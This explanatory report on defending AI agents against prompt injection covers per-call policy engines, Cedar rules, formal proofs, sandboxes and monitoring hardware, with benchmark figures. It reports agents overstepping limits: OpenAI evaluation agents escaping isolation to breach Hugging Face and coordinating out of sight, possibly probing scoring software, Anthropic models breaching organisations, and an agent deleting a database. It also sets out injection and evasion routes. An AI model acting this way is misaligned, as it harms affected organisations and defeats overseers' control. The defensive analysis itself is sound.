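The cloud products mostly attach permissions to an agent or a user, while AgentCap authorizes each tool call separately. The agent submits a request that gives the tool, the arguments and the purpose, and a policy engine outside the model checks it. If the engine approves the request, it issues a signed token for that action, and a gateway checks the token before passing the call to the tool.

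The engine checks seven conditions. The agent must not be under quarantine, its trust score must be high enough, and the tool must be in the catalogue. The stated purpose must be on a list, and the agent must have completed any required earlier steps. The new permission must not form a forbidden combination with those the agent already holds, and sensitive arguments must be supported by a trusted source. In the sample banking policy, a token to send money lasts 30 seconds and allows one payment, and the recipient can't come only from untrusted text.

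That last condition addresses the weakness that delegation doesn't fix. If a document contains an attacker's bank account, the engine refuses a payment to that account even though the user is allowed to make payments. The stated purpose protects less, since the model supplies it and a hijacked model can pick an acceptable purpose from the list. At the shop, the customer may also be the attacker, so the shop would have to treat the customer's message as untrusted and the order record as trusted. This would block refunds to a new bank account.

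Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two collections of simulated tasks with injected instructions. AgentDojo has 949 attacked cases in banking, travel, Slack and office work, and InjecAgent has 1,054.

| Test and model | Successful attacks without AgentCap | With AgentCap | User tasks completed under attack without AgentCap | With AgentCap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 73.61% | 74.88% |
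| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | 75.68% | 75.04% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 74.10% | 62.24% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | 72.96% | 65.37% |

The zero success rates are impressive, but they do not show that AgentCap can't be beaten. Even if the 949 cases were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 0.3%. The attacks were also the same with and without AgentCap, while a real attacker could study its rules and look for a tool-call argument the policy doesn't protect. With GPT-4o, some attacks succeeded through such arguments, and others used a data field that nobody had labelled as untrusted. A third group only aimed to make the model write something, which a check on tool calls cannot prevent.

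When there was no attack, AgentCap lowered the AgentDojo task completion rate by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o (three of 97 tasks) and 7.2 points with GPT-5.4 (seven tasks). Suresh and Gao ran each condition once, so chance could explain part of these differences. Every check they timed took less than 0.2 milliseconds, so speed is not an obstacle.

In smaller tests of single mechanisms, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts by agents to enlarge delegated permissions or reuse them in another session. Its policy analyser also found that two rules conflicted in a customer-service policy with eight permissions, so no agent could delete a customer. That error was safe, but a similar conflict could block refunds.

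The trust score could cause more trouble for a busy shop. It starts at 0.8, and each refused call multiplies it by 0.7, so one refusal lowers it to 0.56. The sample policy requires 0.8 for sending money. Each normal call closes only 1% of the gap to a perfect score of 1, so an agent refused once at its starting score would need 79 normal calls before it could send money again. If it retried the payment twice right away and was refused both times, its score would fall to 0.274, below the threshold for quarantine. An attacker could exploit this by sending messages that provoke refusals, which would delay other customers' refunds.

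### Granting permissions before the steps are known

A company sets permissions in advance, but an agent chooses its steps as it works. With ordinary software, a developer can read the code and list the records it will open. The refund agent may normally need the customer's order and delivery record, but some customers will have received their grinder as a gift. The order then belongs to the person who gave it, so under the intersection rule the agent can't open the one record that could settle the claim.

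The company can grant everything the agent might need, but then a hijacked agent has all those permissions on every ticket. Or it can predict what each task will need. Progent, an earlier system that Suresh and Gao compared with their own, AgentCap, has a model write the permissions for each task as it runs. With GPT-4o and no attacks, Progent completed 68.04% of AgentDojo's tasks and AgentCap completed 78.35%. Under attack, they completed 59.64% and 74.88%. Progent often allowed only the values it had predicted from the task, so it blocked legitimate calls with other values.

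Issuing a permission at the moment of the call avoids some of these refusals, but it still requires planning. Suresh and Gao wrote AgentCap's policies from descriptions of the tools and the users' tasks. They fixed the policies before the tests and wrote no rules for particular attacks, but they knew what the users would ask for. A shop doesn't know every problem its customers will have. If AgentCap's loss of 3.1 to 7.2 percentage points carried over to the shop's 10,000 tickets, staff would have to handle an extra 310 to 720 tickets a day. At five minutes each, that is about 26 to 60 hours of work.

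This shop can probably accept that limitation, because most refunds need the same few records and a single payment, and staff can open the gift-giver's order themselves. But an engineer who asks a coding agent to repair an unfamiliar fault can't say beforehand which files or servers the agent will need, and under time pressure is likely to let it use their own login.

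## Checking each tool call against written rules

A credential determines which services an agent may use, but the agent still chooses what to request from them. For example, the refund agent's token may let it call the payment service, but the model fills in the amount. A policy engine at the gateway can check the amount and the rest of the call before the payment service receives it.

### How the gateway decides

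AWS sells such an engine as AgentCore Policy, which left preview in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains that AgentCore Gateway intercepts each call, the engine evaluates it, and the service logs the decision. Companies write the rules in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed. Once a company attaches the engine to its gateway, the gateway blocks any call that no rule permits.

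The engine evaluates a request with four parts. The principal is whoever makes the request, and the action is the tool they want to use. The resource is what the action applies to, which here is the gateway itself. The context holds everything else, including the tool's arguments. A Cedar rule either permits or forbids requests, and it names the principals, actions and resources it covers. It can also set conditions after the words "when" and "unless", as *AutoCedar* (2026) describes. The engine allows a request only if at least one permit rule matches it and no forbid rule does.

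The shop's refund rule could look like this, following the samples in AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*:

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"ProcessRefund",
  resource
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "refunds" &&
  context.input.refundAmount < 200
};
```

The rule covers callers with a signed token, and "&&" means "and". If this is the shop's only rule, the engine decides three calls as follows.

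| Call | Role is "refunds" | Amount is below 200 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150, role "refunds" | True | True | Allowed, because the permit rule matches |
| $250, role "refunds" | True | False | Refused, because no permit rule matches |
| $150, role "catalogue" | False | True | Refused, because no permit rule matches |

Forbid rules are useful for exceptions. One of AWS's samples forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date. If the shop added this rule, a $150 refund on a four-month-old order would match both rules, and the engine would refuse it whichever rule was listed first.

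The role comes from the signed token, so the model can't change it. The amount comes from the model, but this is safe because the engine checks the same figure that the payment service will pay. The 90-day rule is weaker because, in AWS's sample, the order date is also an argument of the call. A model that misreads the date, or that an attacker has hijacked, can supply a recent one and get an old order refunded. The shop should have the payment service look up the date in its own records.

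If the rules forbid a tool whatever its arguments, the gateway also leaves it off the list of tools it shows the agent, so the model is less likely to try to call it. The gateway must still check each call, because an agent can call a tool that isn't on its list.

The nearest equivalents from the other two large cloud providers are Microsoft's Azure API Management and Google's Apigee. Both are gateways where a company can attach rules to agents' tool calls.

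Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) tested a Cedar-based boundary of this kind in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*. They work at Redpanda, a data company that uses a fuller version in production. In 3,621 trials, agents on four models worked with simulated copies of Jira and ServiceNow, which track work requests. Some tasks included attackers who adapted to the agent's replies. All the agents had instructions in their prompts about what not to do, and some also worked behind the boundary. A trial failed if protected data reached the agent or its answer, or if a forbidden change went through.

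In the main comparison, the failure rate was 57.6% with instructions alone and 0.2% with Redpanda's boundary. The reduction was 41.2 percentage points when groups of related trials were weighted equally. The share of tasks that agents completed fell from 79.1% to 60.9%, but this overstates the loss of useful work, because some agents without the boundary had completed their tasks by leaking data. The share of tasks completed both usefully and safely rose by 21.8 percentage points. The improvement can't all be attributed to the Cedar rules, because the boundary also removes protected fields from the tools' responses. Even with those fields removed, four answers contained a protected value that the agent had reconstructed from other information.

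### Rules that remember earlier calls

Suppose a fraudster sends the shop 500 persuasive emails, each about a different order, and the agent refunds $150 for each one. The engine allows all 500 refunds, a total of $75,000. It can't refuse a refund because there have already been too many, since Cedar evaluates each request without any record of the others.

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes Cedar as "stateless by design" and notes that developers often combine it with a separate store of facts. The shop could keep a running total of refunds in that store and send it with each request. The rule would then work, but the shop would have to write software that updates the total correctly even when two refunds arrive at the same moment.

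In 2026, AWS added temporal policies to AgentCore, which are rules that depend on what has already happened. Companies write them in Dogwood, an open-source language that extends Cedar. According to AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*, a rule can add up what an agent has spent and refuse the next purchase once the budget is gone. It can also require steps to happen in a set order, or require a recorded human approval before an important step. Another kind of rule requires a value in one call to match what an earlier call returned, which would stop an agent from looking up one bank account and paying another. Before enforcing a rule, a company can run it in a mode that only logs what it would have refused, according to AWS's *Temporal policies*.

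These rules look back over one session, so what they can catch at the shop depends on what counts as a session. If every ticket has its own session, a temporal policy can catch an agent that splits a $260 refund into two $130 payments on the same ticket, but not one that issues 500 refunds on 500 tickets.

AWS introduced rate limits at the same time, but these apply per second or per minute. If every ticket led to a refund, the shop would issue about seven refunds a minute. A limit of ten a minute would leave some room for busy periods but allow up to 14,400 refunds a day. The shop therefore needs to enforce its daily cap in the payment service or in a data store that all sessions share. AWS's announcement reports no attack tests or latency measurements, so the case for temporal policies rests on their design.

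A company can also write down the whole permitted sequence of tool calls instead of individual restrictions. *Sapien* (2026) describes these sequences with a version of regular expressions, the notation programmers use for patterns in text. The engine allows a call only if the calls so far, plus the new one, could be the beginning of a permitted sequence. For the refund agent, the sequence might be to open the order, pay no more than its price and send a standard reply. *Sapien* also permits conditions in plain language that a model judges, which makes any rule that uses them partly probabilistic again.

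### Rules about the flow of data

Some rules depend on more than order and totals. For example, whether an agent may send an email can depend on what information went into it. A summary of a public document is harmless, but an email that draws on both a stranger's instructions and a confidential file may be an attempt to steal the file's contents.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a system called FORGE that records these connections. Every message, tool call and result becomes a point in a graph, with a link from each event to any later event it may have influenced. Before an action runs, FORGE applies rules to the part of the graph that leads up to it. Its central example has three rules:

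- An event is tainted if it is untrusted input, or if it depends on a tainted event.
- An event carries a secret if it is sensitive input, or if it depends on an event that carries a secret.
- FORGE refuses an action if it sends something outside, is tainted and carries a secret.

This rule resembles Willison's rule against combining private data, untrusted content and outside communication, but FORGE applies it to each action, so an agent may have all three capabilities as long as no single message combines them. In practice this is strict, because FORGE assumes that everything in a model's context may influence what it writes next. The single-agent version of the shop's refund system reads a customer's email and her order, so the rule would block every reply to her. The shop would need an exception for replies to the address on the order.

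One of FORGE's tests, which resembles the shop's situation, used τ²-Bench. This benchmark simulates customer-service conversations for an airline and a retailer, each with long written policies on bookings, refunds and payments. Three models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) attempted 164 tasks four times each, with and without FORGE. The prompt included the policy in both cases. One set of rules tracked each order's original payment method, which the shop also needs to know to block refunds to any other method.

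On average, task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the retailer. Success rose because FORGE gives the agent the reason for refusing an action, and the agent can then correct itself. However, Gemini's score on the airline tasks fell from 82.5% to 81.0%. The typical check took less than a millisecond, and average running time changed by less than 7%. The simulated customers were not attackers, so the test shows that rules can correct an agent's mistakes but provides little evidence about fraud.

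In a smaller test that did include an attack, GPT-4.1-mini sent a secret file to the attacker in all five trials, even with an instruction in the prompt not to leak data. With FORGE, it never sent the file and still completed all five harmless tasks. The average time per scenario rose from 5.3 seconds to between 7.6 and 11.1 seconds, depending on the rules.

FORGE reads the tool's name and arguments, which is less useful for a coding agent because a single command can start a program that reads any number of files and contacts any number of servers. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) first runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and holds back its network requests. It records the program's requests to the operating system, works out which files the program read, wrote or tried to upload, and checks these actions against the rules. It applies the changes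 and releases the network requests only if the rules allow every action.

Tether also keeps a sensitivity label on every file. Suppose an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential customer list into it, and then uploads the report again. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether allows the first and blocks the second because adding the customer list changed the report's label. The Tether team, most of whom work at Google, argue that engines based on event history, such as AWS's, can follow data only over a fixed number of steps because they keep no labels on files.

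In the main test, the researchers replayed recorded runs from two collections of coding and system-administration tasks. Tether blocked all 344 attacks and 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7%. Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews the commands, caught 91.6% of the same attacks and blocked 9.7% of the harmless runs. When the researchers also gave Auto Mode Tether's rules as text, it blocked fewer harmless runs (3.5%) but also caught fewer attacks (89.2%).

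The test favours Tether because its developers refined the rules on runs from the benchmarks and counted only runs whose every action Tether could trace. They estimate that checking 28.2% of the runs in one collection and 22.1% in the other requires understanding the content. For example, an agent that inserts a malicious line into a file it is allowed to edit breaks no rule about data flow.

Replaying recorded runs also can't show how often blocking a call would make an agent fail its task, because a recorded agent can't try something else after a refusal. Sistla and colleagues say that the tracing slowed their experiments significantly but that faster methods exist. False alarms may be the larger problem, because if one run in 1,000 were an attack, Tether would block about 47 harmless runs for each real attack.

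### Tracking the source of each argument

Blocking every tool call that follows an untrusted document prevents a lot of legitimate work. If an employee asks her agent to pay an invoice that arrived by email, the agent has to read the email and then make a payment. Whether to allow the payment should depend on where the account number came from.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) proposed CaMeL, an early design for tracking this. One model is given only the employee's request and writes a short program to open the email, extract the amount and account number, and make the payment. A second model reads the email and extracts the values, but it can't call any tools. Ordinary software then runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks rules before every call. Instructions hidden in the email can't add a step to the program, but they can still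 change the account number. Because the software has recorded that the number came from the email, a rule can require it to match the company's list of suppliers.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, the benchmark that Suresh and Gao later used for AgentCap. AgentDojo places attacks in the output of the agent's tools and measures separately whether the agent completes the user's task and whether the attacker succeeds. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for a system without defences.

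The design's weakness is that the first model plans before anyone has read the email. If the email says that the supplier has already credited half the invoice, the plan may no longer fit. A refund agent has the same problem when a customer explains that her grinder was a gift.

FORGE keeps the check on arguments but drops the fixed plan. An ordinary agent can read, revise its plan and try again, while FORGE checks each call from outside the agent. Its rules test whether the user requested the effect of the action and whether the destination came from an acceptable source. Palumbo and colleagues compared these rules with those of FIDES, a design that blocks any consequential action once the agent's context contains untrusted text. They also compared them with AgentDojo's own filter, in which a model reads the user's request and selects the tools the agent may use.

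All four versions in the table used GPT-4o. They also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which is itself a simple defence. The researchers ran the whole benchmark five times, with and without attacks.

| Defence added to repeating the request | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
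| Tool filter | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE with FIDES's rules | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE with rules on arguments | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

Checking individual arguments let the agent complete nearly twice as many tasks as FIDES's rules did, with almost the same security. It still lowered task success by 21 percentage points compared with repeating the request alone, which would be hard to accept in a busy office. The average run took 7.70 seconds instead of 5.93. Some of the attacks counted as successful did no harm, because AgentDojo can count a forbidden call even when FORGE has blocked it. Without those cases, the attack success rate was 0.2%, and the remaining attacks affected only the text of the agent's final answer, which FORGE did not check.

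The tool filter let only 3.1% of attacks succeed, with a loss of only 10 points. It would do little for the refund agent, though, because the agent needs the refund tool on most tickets and an attacker wants the same tool. CaMeL's 77% is higher than FORGE's 62.5%, but the two tests used different models and set-ups, so the figures don't show which design is better.

AgentCap applies a similar condition when it issues permission for a call. AWS's temporal policies can apply a simple form of it by requiring a value to match an earlier result. For the shop, the most useful rule of this kind is that the refund amount and payment method must match the order record, regardless of what is in the customer's email.

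### AWS Greenlight and what a proof covers

All these systems need someone to write the rules. AWS Greenlight, released in preview in December 2026, uses a language model to draft them. According to Help Net Security, a company selects material such as procedures, security standards and logs of past tool calls, and Greenlight proposes rules from it. Greenlight starts by denying access to all tools and network destinations, and the company decides which connections to allow. Greenlight then uses automated reasoning, which derives conclusions by mathematical logic, to find conflicts between rules, and routes to resources the agent shouldn't reach. Before accepting a change, the company can see which recorded calls it would have blocked.

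AWS makes strong claims for the result. Amazon's *2026 AWS re:Invent News Brief* (2026) describes the service as "mathematically proving" that agents "keep within bounds". ITWeb quotes Garman as saying that the logic proves there is "no chance of misinterpretation" and no way for an agent to break a specified rule.

What such a proof involves is easiest to see in Cedar, because AWS has explained how its Cedar Analysis tool turns rules into formulas. Suppose the shop wants to be certain that its rules never allow a refund of $200 or more. A program called a solver searches for a request *x* that satisfies:

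allowed(*x*) ∧ refund(*x*) ∧ amount(*x*) ≥ 200

Under the shop's single rule, an allowed refund must be below $200. No number is both below 200 and at least 200, so no request can break the property. This holds for every amount and every caller, without testing each one. If a colleague later adds a rule that lets supervisors refund up to $1,000, the solver will find a request that breaks the property, such as a $200 refund by a supervisor.

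The solver's result is valuable because it covers every scenario at once. Wheatley instead reports AWS as claiming that a rule that holds in one scenario can be trusted in any, but a rule's success in one scenario doesn't prove that it holds in the others.

For the shop, a successful proof means that the engine will never allow a refund of $200 or more, as long as the engine evaluates the rules in the same way as the formula, the facts in the request are correct, and the refund goes through the engine. The proof doesn't establish whether the customer deserved the money or whether the agent will finish the ticket. It also doesn't rule out 500 refunds of $150, unless the shop has written a rule about total refunds and proved that it limits them.

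Tether shows how much can depend on such assumptions. Its developers used Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, to prove seven properties of their rules. One is that an agent that starts without secret data will never receive any, however many permitted actions it takes. The proofs apply to Tether's simplified description of each action, not the command itself. An attacking agent that the developers set against early versions succeeded in up to 40% of attempts, partly because Tether missed hard links, which give a file a second name. The proofs could not have revealed such errors because they didn't cover that part of the software. After the developers corrected the errors, the agent succeeded in none of its attempts.

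### When the translation, the rule or the route is wrong

A manager who writes "refunds below $200 need no approval" may mean $200 per order, while the model that translates the sentence produces a rule of $200 per payment. Both versions are internally consistent, so a solver will find nothing wrong with either. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that their translation from plain language has no formal guarantee. A model may leave out a condition or add one that nobody asked for.

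AWS checks the draft in stages. In AgentCore Policy, a validator first confirms that every tool and argument in the rule exists. Cedar Analysis then checks for rules that allow everything, rules that allow nothing and conditions that can't be true, such as a customer being both a gold and a platinum member. Any errors go back to the model for correction. These checks catch illogical rules, but not a logical rule that says "per payment" when it should say "per order".

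AWS acknowledges the difficulty with a related product that checks a model's answers against a company's policy. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) says that the quality of the results depends on how well the company defines the policy, and AWS's *Prove it part 2* says that the model has to guess what vague descriptions mean. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* explains that this older product has to translate both the policy and the text it checks into logic. Greenlight has an advantage because a tool call already has named arguments, so the company mainly has to get the rules right, and a person can read those before they take effect. That person should also try a few cases whose answers are obvious, such as refunds of $199.99 and $200, and two of $130 on one order. The last case would reveal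 the manager's misunderstanding.

A correct translation doesn't help if the original rule is wrong, such as a limit of $2,000 that someone typed instead of $200. Cedar Analysis partly addresses this problem by comparing two versions of a set of rules and reporting whether the new one allows more. AWS gives the example of a rule that bars limited-edition products from bulk discounts. If someone adds a condition that limits the rule to orders above 200 units, the longer rule looks stricter, but an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount. The same comparison would flag a change from $200 to $2,000 as more permissive.

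Comparing versions of a rule can't flag a limit that was wrong from the start, since there is no earlier version to compare. Greenlight's preview of blocked calls is better at showing that a rule is too strict than that it is too loose, because a rule that is too loose blocks nothing. Drafting rules from past behaviour can also turn existing mistakes into rules. If the refund agent has been splitting large refunds unnoticed for months, this will look like normal practice in the logs. The company has to approve the draft, but the reviewer needs to know the business well enough to recognise the mistake.

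The last objection is that some calls never reach the engine. AWS says its enforcement applies to tool traffic that companies route through the gateway. FORGE has the same limit, since a program that opens its own network connection can avoid the parts of the software that FORGE watches. A proof about the gateway's rules still holds, but only for calls that pass through the gateway.

One remedy is to keep the payment service's password behind the gateway, as Redpanda's design does, so that an agent that finds another route can't log in. Greenlight can enforce its rules in Strands Box, AWS's open-source sandbox for agents, as well as at the gateway. The sandbox should suit the refund agent, which needs only a few tools. It suits a coding agent less well. Sistla and colleagues found that Strands Box has a restricted built-in command line and doesn't support arbitrary Linux programs or general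 Python code.

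## Isolating the computer and network the agent uses

An agent that can run code can act without using its tools. The programs it writes can open files, start other programs and contact servers directly, and the gateway's rules don't apply to any of these actions. The company therefore needs a boundary below the gateway, in the operating system, virtual machine or network, that restricts every program on the agent's machine.

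*Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, from July 2026, describes four weaknesses that kept recurring when a team at the chip maker NVIDIA spent six months attacking AI agents: agents that took requests from anyone on the internal network, tools that could run any code, no limits on outbound network traffic, and plain-text passwords that the agent could access. The team considers code execution the most serious. Lists of approved commands gave limited protection because an approved command, such as one that runs a project's tests, can run whatever code the project contains. Removing the command line may not be enough either, since an agent that can only write files may change a file that another program later runs. The team doesn't say how many agents it tested or how many attacks succeeded, so its findings don't show how common these weaknesses are.

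### Four kinds of isolation

The kernel, the core of an operating system, controls memory, files and network connections. In a process sandbox, the kernel blocks a program from doing anything outside a set of permissions. A container also gives the program its own view of files, processes and the network, but shares the host's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware. A micro virtual machine (microVM) leaves out most of the simulated devices, so it starts faster and gives an attacker less code to exploit. AWS developed Firecracker, an open-source program that runs microVMs. The strictest isolation is a separate physical machine.

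| Isolation | Shared with the host | Start-up time | Cost | Failures it contains | Failures it does not contain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | Kernel, processor, memory | Milliseconds | Almost none | Forbidden file access and connections | A flaw in the kernel |
| Container | Kernel, processor, memory | Usually under a second | Low | The same, plus interference with other containers' files and processes | A flaw in the kernel |
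| MicroVM | Processor, memory, and the hypervisor that divides them | About 125 milliseconds with Firecracker | Low, but each needs memory for its own kernel | An attacker's takeover of the agent's kernel | A flaw in the hypervisor or processor |
| Separate machine | Only the network and management systems | Often minutes | A whole server | Flaws in a hypervisor or a shared processor | Attacks over permitted connections |

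The Firecracker figure comes from AWS itself and is for a minimal system. The other figures are rough because start-up time depends on how much software has to load.

AWS's AgentCore runs each user session in its own microVM. The AWS engineer Vivek Bhadauria explains why in a 2025 talk, which Kazuya provides as an automatically generated transcript in *Keep Your Agents Out of Trouble with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. In an ordinary web service, one program often serves many users. An agent run this way could store information about one customer and use it while serving another. Each AgentCore session has its own memory, files and processor resources, and the platform deletes everything when the session ends.

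This isolation would add little to the shop's memory use. If each of its 10,000 daily tickets needed a five-minute session, about 35 sessions would run at once on average. Firecracker itself adds about 5 megabytes of memory per session, or 175 megabytes in total, though the agent's software would need much more. Giving each session a separate physical machine would take at least 35 servers, and more at busy times.

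None of these options makes up for a credential with too many permissions. The credentials Zenity Labs researchers stole from AgentCore gave access to other agents in the same account, even though each session had its own microVM.

### How AWS's Nitro design separates security from the workload

On a traditional cloud server, the hypervisor and the programs that handle networking, storage and administration run on the same processors as the customers' virtual machines. An attacker who breaks out of a virtual machine may be able to take over those programs as well.

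AWS's Nitro design moves most of this work to cards inside the server that have their own processors and software. The cards handle network traffic, storage and AWS's management commands, while a security chip protects the server's built-in software from tampering. The hypervisor runs on the main processors and does little more than divide those processors and the memory between customers. A customer can also rent a whole server without AWS's hypervisor, and the cards still control its network and storage.

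If a coding agent gains full control of the operating system on such a server, it can turn off that system's firewall. It can't use that control to change the network rules that AWS enforces on the cards, because software on the main processors has no authority over the cards. It could still change the rules if it found a credential for the AWS service the company uses to manage them. The PocketOS agent deleted a database in much the same way, by using a valid token it could access.

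### Setting up the refund agent's sandbox

NVIDIA's team recommends restricting an agent to named, authorised users before anything else. The shop can only partly follow this advice because its agent has to serve strangers. The shop can require customers to sign in, but it must still assume some of them are attackers.

The shop should then restrict the refund agent's access to files. The agent needs to read its own program and write temporary notes to one folder, and nothing in that folder should be executable. The agent must not be able to edit its configuration, or an attacker who took it over on one ticket could change how it handled the next.

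This agent never needs a command line, so the shop can simply forbid it to start new programs. A coding agent does need one, so its owner has to choose which commands to allow and which sources it may install software from. The restrictions must also apply to every program the agent starts. NVIDIA says the controls in OpenShell, its open-source sandbox software, remain in place for such programs.

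Passwords and long-lived keys should be kept outside the sandbox. In OpenShell, a supervisor outside the agent's workload holds the real credentials and adds them to a request only after it has checked the destination and the agent's right to use them. The agent can't leak credentials because it never has them, but it can still misuse the service through permitted requests.

Keeping secrets outside the agent's environment matters even when the network is closed. Egress controls stopped NVIDIA's team from sending credentials out directly, but the team could often get the agent to reveal them in the chat. The refund agent has a similar weakness if it writes its own emails, because a password in its environment could end up in a reply to an attacker. The split design reduces this risk by having the acting agent send only standard replies.

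The shop should deny all egress by default and list the exceptions. The refund agent needs only two, the model service and the gateway, because the gateway can forward the agent's requests to the order database, payment service and email system. The shop should enforce the list outside the sandbox, where the agent can't edit it. When NVIDIA's team attacked agents that had strict egress controls, it had to work entirely through the agents themselves, which often began refusing requests and needed restarting. The team says this made its attacks slower and less reliable, but doesn't say it stopped them.

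The platform should run each ticket in its own short session and delete the session afterwards. An injected instruction would then disappear with the session, unless the agent had saved it to a memory that lasts between sessions. The platform has to copy the log out of the sandbox before deleting the session.

### The cost of each permitted connection

A sandbox with no connections would be very secure, but the refund agent couldn't do anything in it. Bhadauria describes a constant trade-off between the autonomy developers give an agent and the controls they put on it.

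Suppose 5% of the shop's tickets depend on whether a parcel arrived, and an employee needs five minutes to check each one on the delivery company's website. That is 500 tickets and about 42 hours of work a day. Letting the agent open the website itself would save most of that time. But the website may contain text written by strangers, such as delivery notes, and the agent's requests could carry customer data out. Limiting the agent to reading pages wouldn't fully solve this, because even a request to read a page can contain data.

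The shop could instead have the gateway look up the parcel and return "delivered", "in transit" or "lost". The agent would still have only two connections, and no outside text would reach it. This would take more programming, and the agent would lose details such as which neighbour took the parcel in.

Small risks add up with each connection the agent is allowed. If each connection independently had a 1% chance of giving an attacker a way out, two connections would give a 2% chance and thirty would give 26% (1 − 0.99³⁰). The risks of real connections are neither independent nor equal. A website where anyone can open an account is especially dangerous, because an agent could send data to an attacker's account there while connecting only to a permitted address.

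In a September post, NVIDIA (2026) compares agent sandboxes to web browsers, which became safer by isolating each page from the rest of the computer. The comparison is useful but too optimistic, because most web pages work without access to the user's files and accounts, while companies buy agents specifically to use them. A coding agent may need a software library, a code-hosting site and dozens of documentation sites, so its sandbox will have a much weaker boundary than the refund agent's.

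### The Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's misconfigured tests

In July 2026, agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. SecurityBuzz's *Open Secure AI Alliance Targets Security Risks Exposed by Hugging Face Breach* reports that the incident began during a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI. Burt's *NVIDIA Forms Open AI Security Group* says the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model. OpenAI intended the agents' environment to be isolated, but the agents escaped by combining several software flaws. TechSpot's *Nvidia launches safety platform to stop AI agents going rogue* (2026) reports that the incident affected accounts on four services.

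*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Isolation had therefore failed between the agents as well as between them and the internet. TechSpot says the agents were trying to cheat on a benchmark, but METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be finding out how the scoring software worked, not stealing the answers.

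The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI later paused some model training for two weeks, and in September it announced a further pause for its most capable models. NDTV's *Amid AI Agents Going Rogue, Nvidia Launches New Security 'Kill Switch'* reports that by then OpenAI's agents had also breached an Australian government system and tried to access dozens of American government and university websites.

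Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three organisations during cybersecurity tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests were misconfigured, and that harmful software from one of the models ran on 15 systems. NDTV's statement that the agents "broke out" of a supposedly isolated space may be misleading, because agents don't need to break out if the configuration leaves a connection open. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

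Stronger isolation might have helped OpenAI, depending on which flaws the agents used, but it would not have fixed a configuration that allowed the wrong connections. The shop can check for this kind of mistake before the refund agent starts work by trying from inside the sandbox to reach an address that should be blocked.

### What OpenShell and Sentry do

NVIDIA launched its Open Agent Safety Platform on 28 September 2026. It combines OpenShell with Sentry, which monitors agents from separate hardware. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* explains that an agent in an OpenShell sandbox can reach the network only through a supervisor. The supervisor can let the agent read from a service but block it from writing to it. The supervisor acts as a gateway, but the component NVIDIA calls "Gateway" is a different one, which manages sandboxes and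 their policies.

OpenShell also has a policy prover, which uses formal logic to check whether a policy's permissions stay within the operator's limits. If they don't, the prover identifies a permitted action that exceeds those limits. It could establish that a policy lets the refund agent reach only two services, but not that the agent's next refund is deserved. HotHardware says the prover verifies the safety of the agent's actions, which is a broader claim than NVIDIA makes.

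When OpenShell was new, the security company Trend Micro praised its isolation but criticized it for not inspecting what agents told one another through MCP. NVIDIA now says the supervisor can check MCP traffic if the operator configures it to. This answers part of the criticism, but one agent could still mislead another with a false statement in a permitted message.

Sentry runs on BlueField-4, a data processing unit (a networking device with its own processors). Like Nitro, it keeps security functions away from the processors that run the workload. In October, NVIDIA (2026) described a design in which BlueField-4 sits on the machine's only path to the model, so the agent can't reach the model without going through Sentry. One component, DOCA Tower, inspects what the agent and the model send each other. Another reads parts of the machine's memory from outside, and NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service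 Guide* says it needs no software on the machine it monitors.

Blocking an agent's path to the model is an effective way to stop it, because without the model it can't choose its next action. But programs the agent has already started might keep running, so Sentry would also have to block their traffic. Because Sentry reads the conversation with the model, it would have access to the customers' emails and orders, so the shop would have to protect Sentry as carefully as the order database.

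Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* reports that Sentry can also use specialised AI models to look for unusual behaviour. These controls are probabilistic, so they can still misclassify behaviour even though running them on separate hardware protects them from tampering.

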